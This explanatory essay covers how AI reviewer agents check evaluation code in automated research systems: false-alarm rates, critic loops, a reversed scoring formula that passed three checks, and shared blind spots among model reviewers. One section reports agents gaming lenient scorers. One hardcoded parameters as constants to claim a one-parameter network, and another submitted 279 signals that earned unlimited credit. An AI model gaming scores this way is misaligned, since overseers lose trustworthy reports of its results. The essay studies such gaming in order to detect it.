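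OpenAI tested whether its AI code reviewer could find serious problems in software that people had already identified and the code's author had confirmed. The reviewer caught a large share of them, even when it used a small fraction of the tokens spent on writing the code. But when OpenAI reduced the reviewer's token budget, its performance dropped faster on model-written code than on human-written code. The test could not count bugs that both the reviewer and the people had missed.

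### False alarms and when to stop

Suppose that a share b of projects is faulty, and that a reviewer flags a share r of the faulty ones and a share f of the sound ones. The chance that a flagged project is really faulty is

r × b ÷ (r × b + f × (1 − b))

In the test by Luo and colleagues, the agents flagged 78% of faulty projects (r) and 30% of sound ones (f) overall. At those rates, a flagged project has a 72% chance of being faulty if half of all projects are faulty, as in their test. If only one project in ten is faulty, the chance falls to 22%, and somebody would have to investigate three or four sound projects for each faulty one.

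False alarms can also keep a review going forever. Hogan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHALAB*, describe a research system at Morgan Stanley that writes its own evaluation code and reviews it before any experiment starts:

1. A builder agent writes the code that loads and splits the data and computes the metric.
2. A critic agent, which has seen none of the builder's reasoning, looks for leakage, look-ahead and errors in the metric. If it finds a critical problem, the builder revises the code.
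3. Otherwise, a tester agent writes and runs a set of automated tests. The loop ends when the code passes all of them.

The system also stops after a maximum number of rounds, because a language model told to find problems will always find something. If a critic wrongly objected to sound code 90% of the time, the code would need ten rounds on average to pass, and each false objection would prompt an edit that might introduce a real bug.

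Hogan and colleagues say that five to ten rounds resolve every substantive problem and that later objections are trivial. But they could not have counted problems that both the builder and the critic missed. Their main comparisons also don't show how much the critic helped, because every run on a task used the same reviewed code. Reaching the maximum number of rounds doesn't show that the code is sound, since the last version may still be failing its tests.

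At least one metric error occurred despite the review. In a language-model task, the small model GPT-5.1-mini ran 33 experiments but failed to convert its losses into bits per byte, and its scores ranged from zero to infinity. It identified the cause only after it had used up its budget. AlphaLab's best GPU kernel also deserves a second look. It ran 91 times faster than PyTorch's compiled version on KernelBench, where earlier speedups of that size had turned out to be false or to come from flawed tasks.

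### A reversed score that passed every review

Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, describes a system that goes further and chooses its own research problem. In three runs in October 2026, an agent picked an open problem and wrote the program that would score the solutions. Three checks replaced human approval:

- Fixed code ran the scoring program on at least four examples with known outcomes, including invalid solutions that it had to reject or give a low score.
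- A second agent tried to construct invalid solutions that the program would accept. It also checked that the record to beat was up to date.
- After the search, a third agent wrote its own checker for the best solution without seeing the scoring program.

The task in the first run was to find the largest set of code words that remain distinguishable after losing two bits. The second agent caught a serious mistake: the first agent had given the record as 215 words, but a public leaderboard already listed a set of 223. Without the check, the system could have copied a public solution and reported it as a discovery.

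The second run was about sorting networks, fixed sequences of comparisons that put any list of a given length in order. Fewer comparisons are better, and the record for 31 items is 180. The agent wanted the score to rise from 0 at 186 comparisons to 1 at 175, but it entered the two ends in the wrong order. For a network with c comparisons, the system therefore calculated

score = (c − 175) ÷ 11

| Comparisons | Intended score | Actual score |
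|---|---|---|
| 186, a standard design | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 180, the record | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 179, a new record | 0.64 | 0.36 |

All three checks missed this. The fixed code confirmed that the program counted comparisons correctly, but not that a smaller count earned a higher score. The second agent assumed that smaller counts scored higher, as intended, and gave the record's score as 0.545. The agent that wrote the final report noticed that the system had recorded 0.4545, but did not work out why. The third agent was not shown the scoring program, to prevent it from copying a mistake, so it could not have found the fault.

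The search found no valid network with 179 comparisons, so the error did no damage. If it had found one, the system would have treated it as a worse result and left it out of the report. Ganesan had made the same mistake by hand in an earlier chip-design task. Scoring two known solutions and confirming that the better one gets the higher score would catch this mistake in seconds.

### Faults and exploits that agents reported

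Agents that aren't acting as reviewers sometimes report errors in scoring code too. In Ganesan's earlier projects, where a person wrote the scoring code, two agents reported that the checking program they had received crashed because someone had left placeholders in it. Another noticed that two of the benchmark's files were identical. An agent on a different task found that a supplied function produced invalid numbers at one point of the best known solution.

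Agents also exploited lenient scoring four times. In two of those cases, they described the exploit in their own reports before Ganesan noticed it in the scores. One task was to build the smallest neural network that could add ten-digit numbers. An agent took a network with five parameters, rewrote four of them as constants in the program, and claimed a network with one parameter. It listed this change among the risks for a reviewer to consider. In a search for planets in telescope data, an agent wrote in its notebook that two kinds of signal earned unlimited extra credit, and submitted 279 of them.

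Ganesan therefore recommends reading the notebooks as a low-effort way to detect gaming. Of the 39 runs that beat the solution they started from, eight did so wholly or partly because of flaws in the scoring code that Ganesan later fixed. However, Ganesan did not search the records systematically for undisclosed exploits, and four cases are too few to show how often agents admit to them. Reading the notebooks also cannot reveal bugs that the agents did not notice.

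### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Adding reviewers helps most when they miss different things. If eight reviewers each independently missed 60% of a paper's faults, the eight together would miss only about 1.7% (0.6⁸). Real panels miss far more. Yuxiang Wei and colleagues had eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to machine-learning conferences. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports that the eight together failed to mention 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had noted. When the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings.

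Some of those weaknesses may have been matters of opinion, and the analysis gave the models no credit for problems that only they raised. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews of articles better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. Both results can be true, because a panel can write excellent reviews even if all its members miss the same problems. Neither study tested whether models can find bugs in code.

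The gap is probably wider when the reviewer and the author run on the same model. Suppose that 80% of a model's bugs are easy for it to spot and 20% are hard, and that it catches 99% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Its first review would catch 85% of the bugs. Once the author has fixed those, nearly all the remaining bugs are hard, and a second review by the same model would catch only about 34% of them. If the model tends to miss the same bugs each time, the second review would catch even fewer.

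About two thirds of the agents in the 936-agent study ran on Claude models, and Maier reports that agents from the same model family shared blind spots. Shawn Shen had a similar experience after entering a protein-design competition with a team of agents. According to Torres's summary in *No. 036* (2026), Shen said that a separate reviewer agent helped but could not guarantee correct work, because the agents shared assumptions.

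Using a different model as the reviewer removes only some of the assumptions it shares with the agent that wrote the code. Both models can still misunderstand the same task description in the same way. A test with a known answer depends much less on what the reviewer believes. Even a reviewer convinced that the log-loss code is correct will see that random predictions score 0.0, which should only be possible for perfect predictions.

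### Tests written after the result

A reviewer who has already seen a result can choose tests that suit it, even without meaning to. AEVAL avoids this by writing its assertions before anyone sees the output, but in the 936-agent study the referees read the papers before writing the criticisms that became scripts. If a reviewer tries several reasonable statistical tests, one may overturn a sound conclusion by chance, so some of the 77 conclusions that major criticisms overturned may have been right. A reviewer trying to approve a paper could find a favourable test in the same way.

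Tests written in advance can miss bugs that nobody expected, such as a download command that fetched the test set under another name. A reviewer therefore also needs to read the winning code and add tests for what it finds.

Hindsight does the least harm when the new test has the same right answer whatever the result was. For example, a kernel that does nothing should fail, and changing tomorrow's price should not change today's trade, no matter when the reviewer thought of the test. If the test requires a judgement, such as which countries to include in an average, the reviewer can write down the analysis first and then run it on data that neither agent has used.
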